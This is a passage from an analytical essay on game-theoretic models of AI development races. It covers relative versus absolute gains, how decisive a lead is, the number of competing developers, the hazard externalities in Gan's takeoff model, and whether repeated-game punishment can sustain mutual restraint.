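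In *Is it really Overdissipation*, Leininger (2019) connects this behaviour to transfer contests, in which the losers pay the prize. If two companies compete for a transfer of $V$, the winner ends up $2V$ better off than if it had lost, and a company that cares only about its own profit spends $V/2$, which equals the stable effort in the table.

*The Dark Side of the Force* covers contests in which nobody knows how many rivals will take part. Players again make more effort under evolutionary stability than in Nash equilibrium. If entry costs money, they also enter more often and profit less.

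Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, objects that the imitation behind these results is implausible because it can violate individual rationality. A company that keeps imitating a competitor while both lose money will run out of cash, unless investors cover the losses in the hope of later gains.

The result also depends on whom the companies compare themselves with. Han and colleagues simulated 100 developers who copy from the whole population. If these developers played Tullock's game in pairs, stable effort would exceed the Nash level by only 1 percent. Few companies can build the most capable AI systems, so a smaller comparison group looks more realistic for them. How strongly selection acts on these companies is a separate question, because investors pay for expected profits as well as rank.

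### When racing makes the prize larger

So far the developers have divided a prize of fixed size. Suppose instead that its value is

$$\left(\frac{\text{total capability}}{2}\right)^k$$

The prize is still worth 1 if both developers restrain, since each then has a capability of 1. At $k = 0$ the prize never grows, and at $k = 1$ it doubles when total capability doubles. Each developer receives a share proportional to its capability, cares only about its own profit and pays nothing extra to race.

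| $k$ | Race alone | Both race | Both restrain | Restrain alone | Disaster risk above which both prefer mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |

With $k = 0.5$ and no risk of disaster, the game is a Deadlock. Even with the racing cost of 0.10, mutual racing beats mutual restraint once $k$ exceeds 0.26.

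At $k = 1$ the developers are no longer in a contest, because each earns half its own capability whatever its rival does.

If mutual racing leads to disaster with probability $d_2$, it is worth $(1-d_2)\,2^k/2$ to each developer. Mutual restraint is worth 1/2, so both prefer it when $d_2$ is above $1 - 2^{-k}$, which gives the last column of the table. Mutual restraint can still be unstable even when both prefer it to mutual racing. Suppose the risk is the same whether one developer races or both do. At $k = 0.5$, a developer does better by racing alone than by joining in restraint up to a risk of 39 percent, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma between 29 and 39 percent and a stag hunt above that. At $k = 1$ there is no prisoner's dilemma. Both developers want to race below 50 percent, and above it each prefers restraint if it trusts the other to do the same.

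The prize can also shrink. If more capable rivals undercut each other's prices, their total profits may fall while their products improve, which might benefit customers. At $k = -0.5$, a developer gets 0.54 if it races alone, 0.50 if both show restraint, 0.35 if both race and 0.27 if it alone shows restraint. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma even with no racing cost or risk of disaster.

Growth matters less to developers that care about rank. At $w = 1$, doubling the prize for both changes nothing, because the gap between them is still zero.

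### Grieco, Snidal and Powell

Political scientists had a version of this dispute about states. Both sides assumed anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states to enforce agreements. Neoliberal institutionalists thought states could often cooperate anyway, especially with the help of international institutions. Many of them described the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma in which each state fears the other will cheat. One of them, Arthur Stein, acknowledged that this approach assumed states consider only their own returns.

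Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, gave the realist reply that neoliberals had misunderstood how anarchy discourages cooperation. Realists hold that a state fears being cheated and also fears that its partner will gain more than it does. Inspections can't remove the second fear, because a treaty that everyone obeys may still leave one side further ahead.

Suppose a treaty is worth 2 to one state and 3 to the other. The first state would accept it if it cared only about its own gain. With $w = 1$, it would score the treaty at $2 - 3 = -1$ and refuse. Most states are presumably somewhere in between. The realist worry can be written as a state's own gain minus a penalty $g$ for each unit by which the other gains more. Dividing by $1+g$ gives the relative payoff with $w = g/(1+g)$. A state that minds the gap as much as it values its own gain has $g = 1$ and so $w = 0.5$,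 and $w$ stays below 1 for any finite $g$.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but argued that they matter much less when there are more states. Suppose a third state gains nothing from the treaty above, and each state compares its gain with the average gain of the others. The state that gains 2 now compares this with an average of 1.5, so it signs. With ten states, eight of which gain nothing, the average is 0.33. A state that refuses to cooperate with one partner falls behind all the states that do cooperate, so relative gains may affect which states cooperate with each other more than whether any cooperate.

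Agreements to restrain AI development fit this argument badly, because members become weaker relative to outsiders. Suppose three developers face the usual choice between capability 1 and 2. If all race, each earns 0.233. If two agree to restrain while the third keeps racing, the two earn 0.25 each and the outsider earns 0.40. A developer that cares only about its own profit would therefore narrowly prefer to sign, but one that subtracts more than 0.18 times its rivals' average profit from its own would refuse. In this example, the presence of a third developer makes relative gains a bigger obstacle to agreement.

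Snidal also argued that relative gains matter much less if the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma in absolute terms. How much less depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman's stag hunt gave each state 10 for mutual restraint and 2 for racing alone, so a state would prefer racing alone only if its weight $w$ were above 0.8. The milder stag hunt in the shared-risk example, with probabilities of 30 and 40 percent, becomes a prisoner's dilemma once $w$ passes 0.125.

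Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, objected to treating the concern with relative gains as a preference. In Powell's model, the concern depends on the constraints states face, above all whether one could profitably use force against another. In the example of the treaty worth 2 and 3, the state that gained more could later use its lead to try to seize 4 from the other. If its losses in the war would be 5, it won't attack, and the other state can safely sign. If its losses would be only 1, the other state expects to end up with −2 and refuses, so it seems to care about its rival's gains even though it cares only about its own.

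With this change, neoliberal and realist predictions become special cases of a single model. The remedy also changes, because states that fear attack can be helped by anything that makes a lead harder to exploit, including better defences. If states simply disliked trailing, little short of dividing the gains evenly would help.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco argued that Snidal had used assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument. He considered Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains. Snidal replied with another proof that this concern weakens as the number of states grows, this time without the assumptions Grieco disputed.

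A blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), argues that the dichotomy is more misleading than helpful. Its example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India. The agreement confirmed the existing line, so China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted. Both countries benefited from the goodwill that followed, but it didn't change how they had divided the land. AI agreements may also combine a division with a shared benefit. A limit on computing power preserves somebody's lead, while the lower risk of disaster benefits everyone.

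### The rivalry coefficient

A relative payoff also appears in a recent model of AI development. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give each of two competing economies the security payoff

$$U_i = m_i - \psi\, m_j$$

where $m_i$ measures what economy $i$'s AI agents can do, $m_j$ is the same for its rival, and $\psi$ is a positive number that they call the rivalry coefficient. They assume that alignment, meaning how well the agents serve human intentions, slows the growth of capability. An economy that pauses to improve alignment loses ground if its rival continues, so each reduces alignment to the lowest viable level. They call this a prisoner's dilemma.

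The formula doesn't quite support that. One more unit of an economy's own capability adds exactly 1 to its payoff, whatever the value of $\psi$, so an economy with no rivalry ($\psi = 0$) would neglect alignment just as much. In a Tullock contest, the relative weight makes racing more attractive because each side's effort takes part of the prize from the other, but here an economy's own progress doesn't affect its rival's capability.

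$\psi$ does change whether the two economies are better off both racing or both showing restraint. Suppose restraint gives a capability of 1 and racing a capability of 2. At $\psi = 0.5$, mutual racing is worth 1 to each economy and mutual restraint 0.5, so the game is a Deadlock. At $\psi = 1.5$, they are worth −1 and −0.5, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The boundary is at $\psi = 1$, where a gain in the rival's capability lowers an economy's payoff as much as an equal gain in its own raises it.

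For smaller values, the dilemma has to come from the harm that misaligned AI would do. Catalini and colleagues discuss that harm at length, but this payoff has no term for it. They justify the omission by saying that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misalignment a later one. Governments may think that way, but the argument relies on their impatience, and an impatient government might neglect alignment even without a rival.

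### Firms and states

For companies, self-interest is the natural starting point, because shareholders generally want profits and gain nothing from a competitor's losses in themselves. The relative weight may even be negative, as in Milchtaich and Zahojay's example of two firms that hold stock in each other. In the running example, a developer stops racing once it counts more than 40 percent of its rival's profit as its own gain.

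Catalini and colleagues extend their rivalry argument to AI laboratories, but it is harder to justify for laboratories than for states, because a competitor can drive a laboratory out of business but can't invade it. For companies, it is more useful to ask whether they are dividing a fixed market or enlarging it, and their financial accounts can help answer that. If several developers' profits rise together as their systems improve, the prize is probably growing, and the developers have less to gain from an agreement than a fixed-share model implies. Executives or founders who care about being first could still push the weight on relative gains above zero, and profits alone won't reveal that.

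According to *Keep the Future Human* (2023), governments say they want AGI for economic and scientific leadership, while military leaders privately see a possible revolution in warfare and want to get it first. The essay states this without hedging, although outsiders can't check what is said in closed meetings. The two motives still belong in different models, because economic growth can benefit both countries, while a military lead can't, except through whatever stability it brings.

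How much a state cares about relative gains also depends on the other state. The Open University's *China and the USA* notes that even many realists don't think states care only about relative capabilities, though such concerns weigh more against a powerful and antagonistic rival. States that cared about nothing else would accept only agreements that preserved their relative positions. China and the United States probably give relative gains a high weight in dealing with each other, and they are the two most important states in AI. Snidal's argument that relative gains matter less when there are more states therefore offers little reassurance here.

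Powell's account seems to fit them better than spite does. *Against racing to AGI* points out that losing a race would be much less frightening if AI didn't give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, since the winner couldn't dominate the other states and they might catch up. The moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues works the same way. Its winner's advantage $W$ depends partly on how hostile the states are, how far the benefits spill over and how quickly winning turns into military power. But $W$ reduces only what the loser receives. A state in that model never minds its rival's success in itself, and it races harder when $W$ is high because losing would leave it with less.

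AGI might eventually ease the problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that it could make scarcity a much smaller source of conflict, help monitor arms control agreements and allow countries to make binding commitments, though it could also give them new means of coercion. This help would come only after somebody had built AGI. Until then, a government that couldn't defend itself against a rival with better AI would have reason to refuse any treaty that left it slightly behind, even if it wished its rival no harm. If it could defend itself, it could judge the treaty mainly by its own gains.

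## Models of AI races: how decisive a lead is and how many developers compete

Most of the games above offer only two choices, racing or restraint. Other models let each developer choose how much safety to give up for speed. They can show how much more dangerous a race becomes if a small lead is more decisive, or if another developer joins.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Team $i$ has a capability $x_i$ and chooses a level of safety $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is $x_i - s_i$. The team with the highest score wins, however narrowly. Its AI is safe with probability $s_i$ and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts every team.

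A team gets 1 if it wins safely, $1-e$ if another team wins safely, and 0 after a disaster, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Enmity resembles the relative weight $w$, but a self-interested developer that gets nothing when it loses has $w = 0$ and $e = 1$. A developer that also subtracts $w$ times its rival's prize has $e = 1 + w$.

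Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and $e = 1$. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the other team could choose slightly less than 0.4 and win. It would then get almost 0.4, whereas it would get nothing by letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety until overtaking no longer pays, which happens at 0.2. The winner's AI then causes a disaster 80 percent of the time. In general, if the leader is ahead by $\Delta$, the second team is indifferent between overtaking and losing when $s - \Delta = (1-e)s$, so the leader's safety is

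$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to the maximum of 1. Halving the enmity in the example doubles the leader's safety to 0.4.

The result for which the paper is best known concerns information. One might expect teams to be more careful when they know where they stand, but Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. To see the size of the effect, let $e = 1$ and let each team's capability be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. In equilibrium, the chances of disaster are:

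| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know its position in the race gains little from a small cut in safety, because it will probably win or lose by more than the cut would change. If it knows that it is just behind, it can win by making the same cut.

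The table also shows that disaster is more likely with more teams. The best two are then more likely to be close together, and each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking a risk. Disaster is also more likely if risk-taking matters more than skill. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster for two fully informed teams rises from 42 to 67 percent.

All the teams would prefer a safer race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives the expected payoff of each of $n$ teams as

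$$\left[\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}(1-e)\right] \times \text{expected safety}$$

For two teams with $e = 1$, this is half the expected safety, or 0.50 each if they know nothing and 0.29 each if they know everything. Before they find out who is ahead, both would therefore accept a rule that made them behave as if they knew nothing. The windfall clause in the paper's title is a promise by AI companies to share extraordinarily large profits. If losers could count on a share, losing would be less bad, which amounts to a lower $e$.

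### When the leader can still lose

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, object to this model's assumptions that a team with even the tiniest lead is certain to win and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Real technology races also depend on luck, such as whether a new algorithm works.

They replace the first assumption with a difference-form contest success function, in which a parameter $m$ measures decisiveness. As $m$ grows without limit, their model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues. Hirshleifer's logistic formula, applied to the difference in scores, illustrates what $m$ does. With $e = 1$ and two teams that know each other's capability, the chances of disaster are:

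| Decisiveness $m$ | Teams are level | One team is 0.5 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% |
| 4 | 50% | 39% |
| 10 | 80% | 58% |
| no limit | 100% | 50% |

When the teams are level, a more decisive race is always more dangerous here. At $m = 2$ a team would gain too little by cutting safety, while in a fully decisive race each team cuts its safety to nothing. In the right-hand column, where one team is behind, a race at $m = 10$ is riskier than a fully decisive one. The team that is behind has a safety of only 0.13 at $m = 10$ and still wins a fifth of the time, though it would never win a fully decisive race. Emery and colleagues accordingly find that more decisive races are at least as dangerous "under most parameter values".

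Whether a regulator should want developers to reveal their capabilities depends on how decisive a small lead is. If capabilities become public, teams may discover that they are close and cut corners, or that they are far apart and take more care. In a highly decisive race the first effect is larger, so Armstrong and colleagues are right that public knowledge makes things worse than if each team knows only its own capability. In a less decisive race, publishing capabilities usually makes the race safer, because all except closely matched teams respond by taking much more care.

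Emery and colleagues also let the loser's AI cause harm. Overall safety is then a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's precautions, and for plausible weights the danger rises as the loser's precautions count for more. This is partly because losers tend to be weaker teams, which cut more corners, and partly because each team relies on the other to be careful, much as countries do with carbon emissions. Enmity does the most damage when the race is decisive and the winner's own precautions count for little.

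### Splitting an industry into more firms

In *Racing to the precipice*, each extra team brings its own capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources, such as chips or researchers, among more firms. Each firm splits its share between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When the industry is more fragmented, firms together put more of the pool into speed, which makes AGI more likely to end in doom if it is built.

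They also find that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size, but above that size it races even though it expects to lose by achieving AGI. Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

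A simplified example, which isn't their model, shows how the sign can change. A fixed pool of resources is split equally among the firms, and each firm's chance of reaching AGI first equals its share of all spending on speed. If a firm gets there first, the chance of doom is 35 percent, plus one percentage point for every percent of its resources it spent on speed. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, and doom is worth −1 to every firm.

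| Firms | Resources put into speed | Chance of doom | Value of winning | Value if a rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 48% | 0.04 | −0.48 |
| 3 | 16% | 51% | −0.03 | −0.51 |
| 5 | 19% | 54% | −0.07 | −0.54 |
| 10 | 20% | 55% | −0.10 | −0.55 |

With three or more firms, even the winner expects to be worse off than if nobody had built AGI. But each firm would lose far more if a rival won, so it keeps competing. This resembles Tan's "suicide region", except that a developer in this model can also reduce the danger by spending less on speed.

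Restricting chips might slow such a race, but it would not always make it safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but raises the risk of doom only when the number of firms is above the critical market size. With fewer firms, extra resources may make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A public project that puts safety first might also help, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful, but the government would still need a way to stop it from joining the race.

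### What one more month of delay is worth

In the models above, the only chance of disaster comes when somebody wins. In Gan's model, the danger builds up month by month during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes 5 percent of its compute to safety research, chooses a constant share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

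Slowing down gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also means more months of exposure to the danger at each level. In Gan's main scenario the first effect is larger, so delay makes a catastrophe less likely. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard $H$, which gives a probability of catastrophe of $1 - e^{-H}$. The value of a month, $V$, is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers $H$. (In earlier sections $V$ stood for the value of the prize.)

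Developer $n$ wants to maximise

$$U_n = e^{-H_{\text{all}}}\; e^{-rT_n}\,(\Pi p_n + B)$$

The first factor is the probability that no developer causes a catastrophe, because a single catastrophe destroys everyone's stake. $H_{\text{all}}$ is the average of the hazards produced by the $N$ developers' chosen speeds. The second factor discounts the payoff at a monthly rate $r$ over the time $T_n$ the developer takes to finish. If it survives, the developer has a business worth $B$, plus a prize of $\Pi$ if it becomes the commercial leader, which happens with probability $p_n$ under the logit contest described earlier. Every month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by $e^{\kappa}$, so $\kappa$ measures how decisive a lead is.

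Now suppose one of $N$ equal developers considers finishing a month earlier. The month adds $V/N$ to the total hazard, since its own work creates only one $N$th of the danger. It gains $r$ because money sooner is worth more than money later. It also gains $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$ from its better chance of winning, where $\pi = \Pi/(\Pi + NB)$ is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to earn. The developer is content with its speed when the cost equals the gain. Multiplying both sides by $N$ gives the racing condition

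$$V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Under a common rule, everyone changes speed together. The industry then counts the whole of $V$, and nobody's odds of winning improve. All that remains in favour of speed is the discount rate:

$$V = r$$

With three developers, Gan uses $r = 0.25$ percent a month, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$. A common rule would add delay as long as each extra month lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A racing developer delays another month only if doing so lowers the hazard by at least 0.083, 33 times as much. Of that 0.083, discounting accounts for 0.0025, the danger each developer imposes on the other two (which Gan calls the hazard externality) for 0.005, and the contest for the remaining 0.075.

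Gan keeps $r$ constant regardless of the risk. Tan cites a result by the economists Growiec and Prettner that people become more impatient as the risk of extinction rises. If developers do too, $r$ would rise with the risk, and even a common rule would allow more speed than Gan calculates.

### What Gan assumes and what follows

Gan's inputs include an 18-month race, a 75 percent probability of catastrophe and the number of developers, all taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios. The group also judged that a strict safety regime would lower the probability of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would have the same effect and uses this assumption to determine how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

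Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, that compute doubles every six months, and that the prize makes up half of what the industry stands to earn. Gan chooses the contest sensitivity $\kappa$ to fit the assumption about research rather than measuring it. At that value, a developer a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning.

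What follows from these inputs is how developers would behave under other conditions:

| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of 12 months at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
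| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three race, contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three race, contest twice as decisive | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule is close to a ban, leaving only 0.06 percent of compute for capability research. Development still finishes because Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling. After 69 months, compute has grown almost 3,000-fold, so 0.06 percent of it is more than all the compute a developer started with. It is doubtful that investors would keep paying for this growth while research almost stood still, and if they stopped, the same share would delay AI for much longer. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe only to 47 percent.

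The results depend heavily on how decisive a lead is. If a month's lead counted for half as much, developers would cut research from 50 to 8 percent of their compute, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 49 percent. If it counted for twice as much, they would put everything except the fixed safety share into research.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Gan separates the effects of the contest and the hazard externality by removing one at a time. A common rule would reduce the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If the prize no longer depends on speed, the probability falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 63 points, or 91 percent of that reduction. But if each developer first has to take into account all the danger it creates, the probability falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 27 points, or 39 percent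 of the reduction.

The contest's contribution depends on whether one removes it before or after the hazard externality, because the effects of the two multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the danger it creates gives three times as much weight, relative to that danger, to everything it gains from speed, including better odds of winning. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains about 65 percent of the gap. Gan's abstract gives "over ninety percent" for the main scenario, but that figure applies only if one removes the contest first.

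The split also depends on how dangerous full speed is. If Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at 25 instead of 75 percent and refits the model, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap when removed first, 20 percent when removed second, and 44 percent on average. Below a probability of about 12 percent, no value of $\kappa$ makes developers choose to spend half their compute on research, because discounting and the hazard externality would already make them spend more than half.

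Gan notes that in surveys, the median AI researcher puts the probability of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent, below this limit. Those answers don't assume a rapid takeoff, so estimates that assume one should be higher. Even so, someone who thinks full-speed development is unlikely to cause a catastrophe can't use Gan's calculation to blame the race on commercial rivalry.

### Two, three or more developers

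Gan finds that an extra developer makes all the others race harder. Each one takes into account a smaller fraction of the danger it creates and has one more rival to take the prize from. To accept a month of delay, a racing developer requires a hazard reduction of 5.0 percent with two developers, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. The corresponding research shares are 11, 50 and 95 percent.

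This assumes that the total danger at a given speed stays the same however many developers there are, so each of four developers is three quarters as dangerous as each of three. That could be reasonable if they all make similar mistakes. If each new developer instead adds a full danger of its own, the condition becomes 7.5, 8.3, 8.0 and 7.5 percent a month with two, three, four and five developers. Beyond three, developers might slow down a little as others enter, because the prize is a smaller share of what the industry stands to earn, while each developer takes into account the same share of the danger it creates. The overall probability of catastrophe still rises with each added developer up to five, because more developers are creating danger.

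Both versions give every new developer its own compute. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead hold total compute fixed and find that splitting it among more developers raises the danger. A government breaking up a large AI company would be closer to their case, and a newly funded competitor would be closer to Gan's. In all these calculations, having more firms makes the industry as a whole more dangerous, though for different reasons. A merger that also increased the combined firm's lead over the next one could change the race in ways that models of equal firms don't cover.

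### Publishing results and auditing safety

If every developer immediately published all its capability findings, they would all advance together. In Gan's model, this slows them to the same pace as a common rule would. The contest disappears because nobody can get ahead. The hazard externality also disappears, because each developer's research moves the whole industry forward. The research's effects on the shared danger and on everyone's arrival date shrink in the same proportion, so each developer balances them as the industry would.

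Gan's developers share the work itself, so nobody is behind. When information is public in *Racing to the precipice*, by contrast, teams learn who is ahead but can't use one another's work, so a team that finds itself slightly behind has a reason to cut safety.

Complete publication would be hard to achieve. A delay before release would give the publisher an equally long head start, and a developer could gain by keeping some of its research secret. Foreign rivals would also read the findings. Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the model, although they may be the main reason governments would object.

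Safety audits are a more common proposal. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, calls for controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. If audits made every developer spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, they would have the same effect as the safety rule described earlier. Developers would speed up, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent.

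Developers also speed up if safety research becomes more productive. At an unchanged speed, a 25 percent improvement would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent. But when less danger remains, a month of delay removes less of it, so developers raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent and the probability falls only to 66 percent. The faster race also cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain from larger improvements. The remaining gain is substantial, so the result supports adding a speed limit to audits rather than abandoning them.

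### If only one developer slows down

Suppose one of Gan's three developers adopts the research share that a common rule would set, 0.06 percent. Its rivals slow down too, but only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the same rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Milder restrictions do only slightly better in proportion, achieving 28 percent of the common rule's reduction at a research share of 5 percent and 30 percent at a share of 10 percent:

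| Research share of the restrained developer | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | Same share for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. According to UChicago Harris, they find that if one firm credibly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down in response, and all the firms may end up better off, including the one that made the commitment.

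In the simplified example with two firms, each put 13 percent of its resources into speed. If one commits to 8 percent, the other's best reply is 11 percent, and the chance of doom falls from 48 to 45 percent. The committed firm's expected payoff improves from −0.22 to −0.20 and its rival's from −0.22 to −0.13. The rival slows down because losing to a safer firm is less dangerous, so it has less reason to sacrifice safety to win.

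Gan's developers have no such reason, because every developer adds to the danger whether or not it wins. Beating a reckless rival therefore doesn't prevent the harm the rival's system might do. If a rival becomes more careful, everyone is more likely to survive, but this multiplies a developer's payoff by the same factor whatever speed it chooses. The developer's best speed can therefore change only if its odds of winning the prize change.

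Better odds have two effects. A developer that is more likely to win has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But with three or more equal developers, each has less than an even chance at first, and a head start is worth most when the chance is close to even. A rival's restraint moves the others closer to that point, which is a reason to speed up. Gan shows that for a small act of restraint, the first effect is larger only if

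$$\frac{\Pi}{B} > N(N-2)$$

With two developers this always holds, so when one slows down, the other does too, as in the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. With three, it holds only if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer would have without it. The threshold rises to eight times with four developers and fifteen times with five. Gan's main scenario has three developers and a prize worth exactly three times what each would have without it, so a small slowdown by one has no effect on its rivals, although a large one makes them slow down somewhat. With four developers and the same prize, a small slowdown by one would give the others a stronger incentive to speed up, but they couldn't, because they already put as much compute into research as the model allows.

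The disagreement therefore probably comes from how the models treat danger and the resources that a slower developer saves. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, resources that a firm takes away from speed go to safety, which makes the firm less dangerous if it wins. In Gan's model they go to customers, and the developer's system remains dangerous even if the developer loses. A company that slows down can reasonably hope that others will follow if most of the danger comes from the winner. If every advanced system is dangerous regardless of who finishes first, that hope has to rest on how the company's restraint affects the competition for the prize.

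Neither result means that a joint pledge would hold without enforcement. At the pace of Gan's common rule, a month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percent, far less than the 8.3 percent a racing developer demands, so each developer would gain by breaking the pledge. The calculation assumes that rivals can't respond, because each chooses its research share once for the whole takeoff period. But the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can change their speed at every moment, so if one breaks away, the other may soon race too.

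## Whether restraint can last when developers respond to each other

Real developers can watch each other and change course within months, unlike those in Gan's model. A developer that expects its rival to start racing as soon as it does may decide that breaking a pledge isn't worth it.

### Racing as a punishment

Suppose the two developers in the running example play the same game once a year, for a new prize of 1 each time. (The prize and the racing cost of 0.10 are still invented.) Each follows a grim trigger strategy, which means it restrains until the other races, then races forever.

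A developer that races first gets 0.567 instead of 0.50 in that period, a gain of 0.067. In every later period it gets 0.40 instead of 0.50, a loss of 0.10. How it weighs the gain against the losses depends on its discount factor $\delta$, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. All the later losses together are as bad as losing $0.10 \times \delta/(1-\delta)$ today, so restraint is the better choice when

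$$\delta \ge \frac{\text{gain}}{\text{gain}+\text{loss}} = \frac{0.067}{0.067+0.10} = 0.40$$

If a period is a year, this takes very little patience. A company that values next year's profit half as much as this year's would still restrain itself. But the discount factor must also include the chance that the contest ends. If $\delta$ would otherwise be 0.9, and in each period there is a 60 percent chance that somebody wins outright, the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and restraint fails. It also fails if both developers know which period will be the last. Both would race in that period, since neither could be punished later. Because they would race then anyway, threatening to do so deters nobody in the period before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so both race from the start.

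A relative payoff makes the threat much weaker:

| Relative weight $w$ | Gain from racing first | Loss in each later period | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.067 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.217 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.233 | 0 | 1 |

At $w = 1$, mutual racing is no worse for the developer than mutual restraint, so the threat of mutual racing as punishment cannot sustain restraint, however patient the developer is.

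The threat also does nothing to deter a self-interested developer if racing has no cost, because mutual racing then gives each developer 0.50, the same as mutual restraint. If racing costs 0.15, the gain from racing first is 0.017 and the loss in each later period is 0.15, so a discount factor of 0.10 is enough to sustain restraint. Threats of this kind therefore most easily prevent the races that would hurt the developers most.

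Racing forever is also a harsher punishment than the developers usually need. At a discount factor of 0.9, one period of mutual racing followed by a return to restraint is enough to deter a self-interested developer, and four periods are enough to deter one with $w = 0.5$. Short punishments are safer if a developer might wrongly conclude that its rival has cheated. Restraint is still not the only equilibrium, because both developers will race if each expects the other to race whatever happens.

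### Smaller cuts need less patience

Developers that can choose any level of effort can also agree on partial restraint. Economists have studied repeated contests since at least 1994, when Bruce Linster wrote about cooperative rent seeking. The simplest case is Tullock's contest with a prize of 1 and decisiveness of 1, in which two developers that meet only once each spend 0.25 and keep 0.25.

Suppose they agree to spend $x$ each instead. Each then keeps $\frac{1}{2} - x$. A developer that cheats by choosing its best reply keeps $(1-\sqrt{x})^2$ for one period, and after that both go back to spending 0.25. Putting these payoffs into the condition above gives

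$$\delta \ge \frac{2(1-2\sqrt{x})}{3-2\sqrt{x}}$$

| Agreed cut in spending | Profit of each | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.275 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.375 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 0.475 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Even very impatient developers can sustain a small cut, because cheating on it gains them almost nothing. A complete halt requires the most patience, because a developer that cheats can take the whole prize with almost no effort. With $n$ developers, a complete halt requires a discount factor of at least $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.75 for three developers and 0.83 for five. This requirement comes partly from the ratio form, in which any effort beats none. In the running example, where a restrained developer still has a capability of 1, the requirement stays at 0.40 when a third developer is added.

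### How long cheating can go unnoticed

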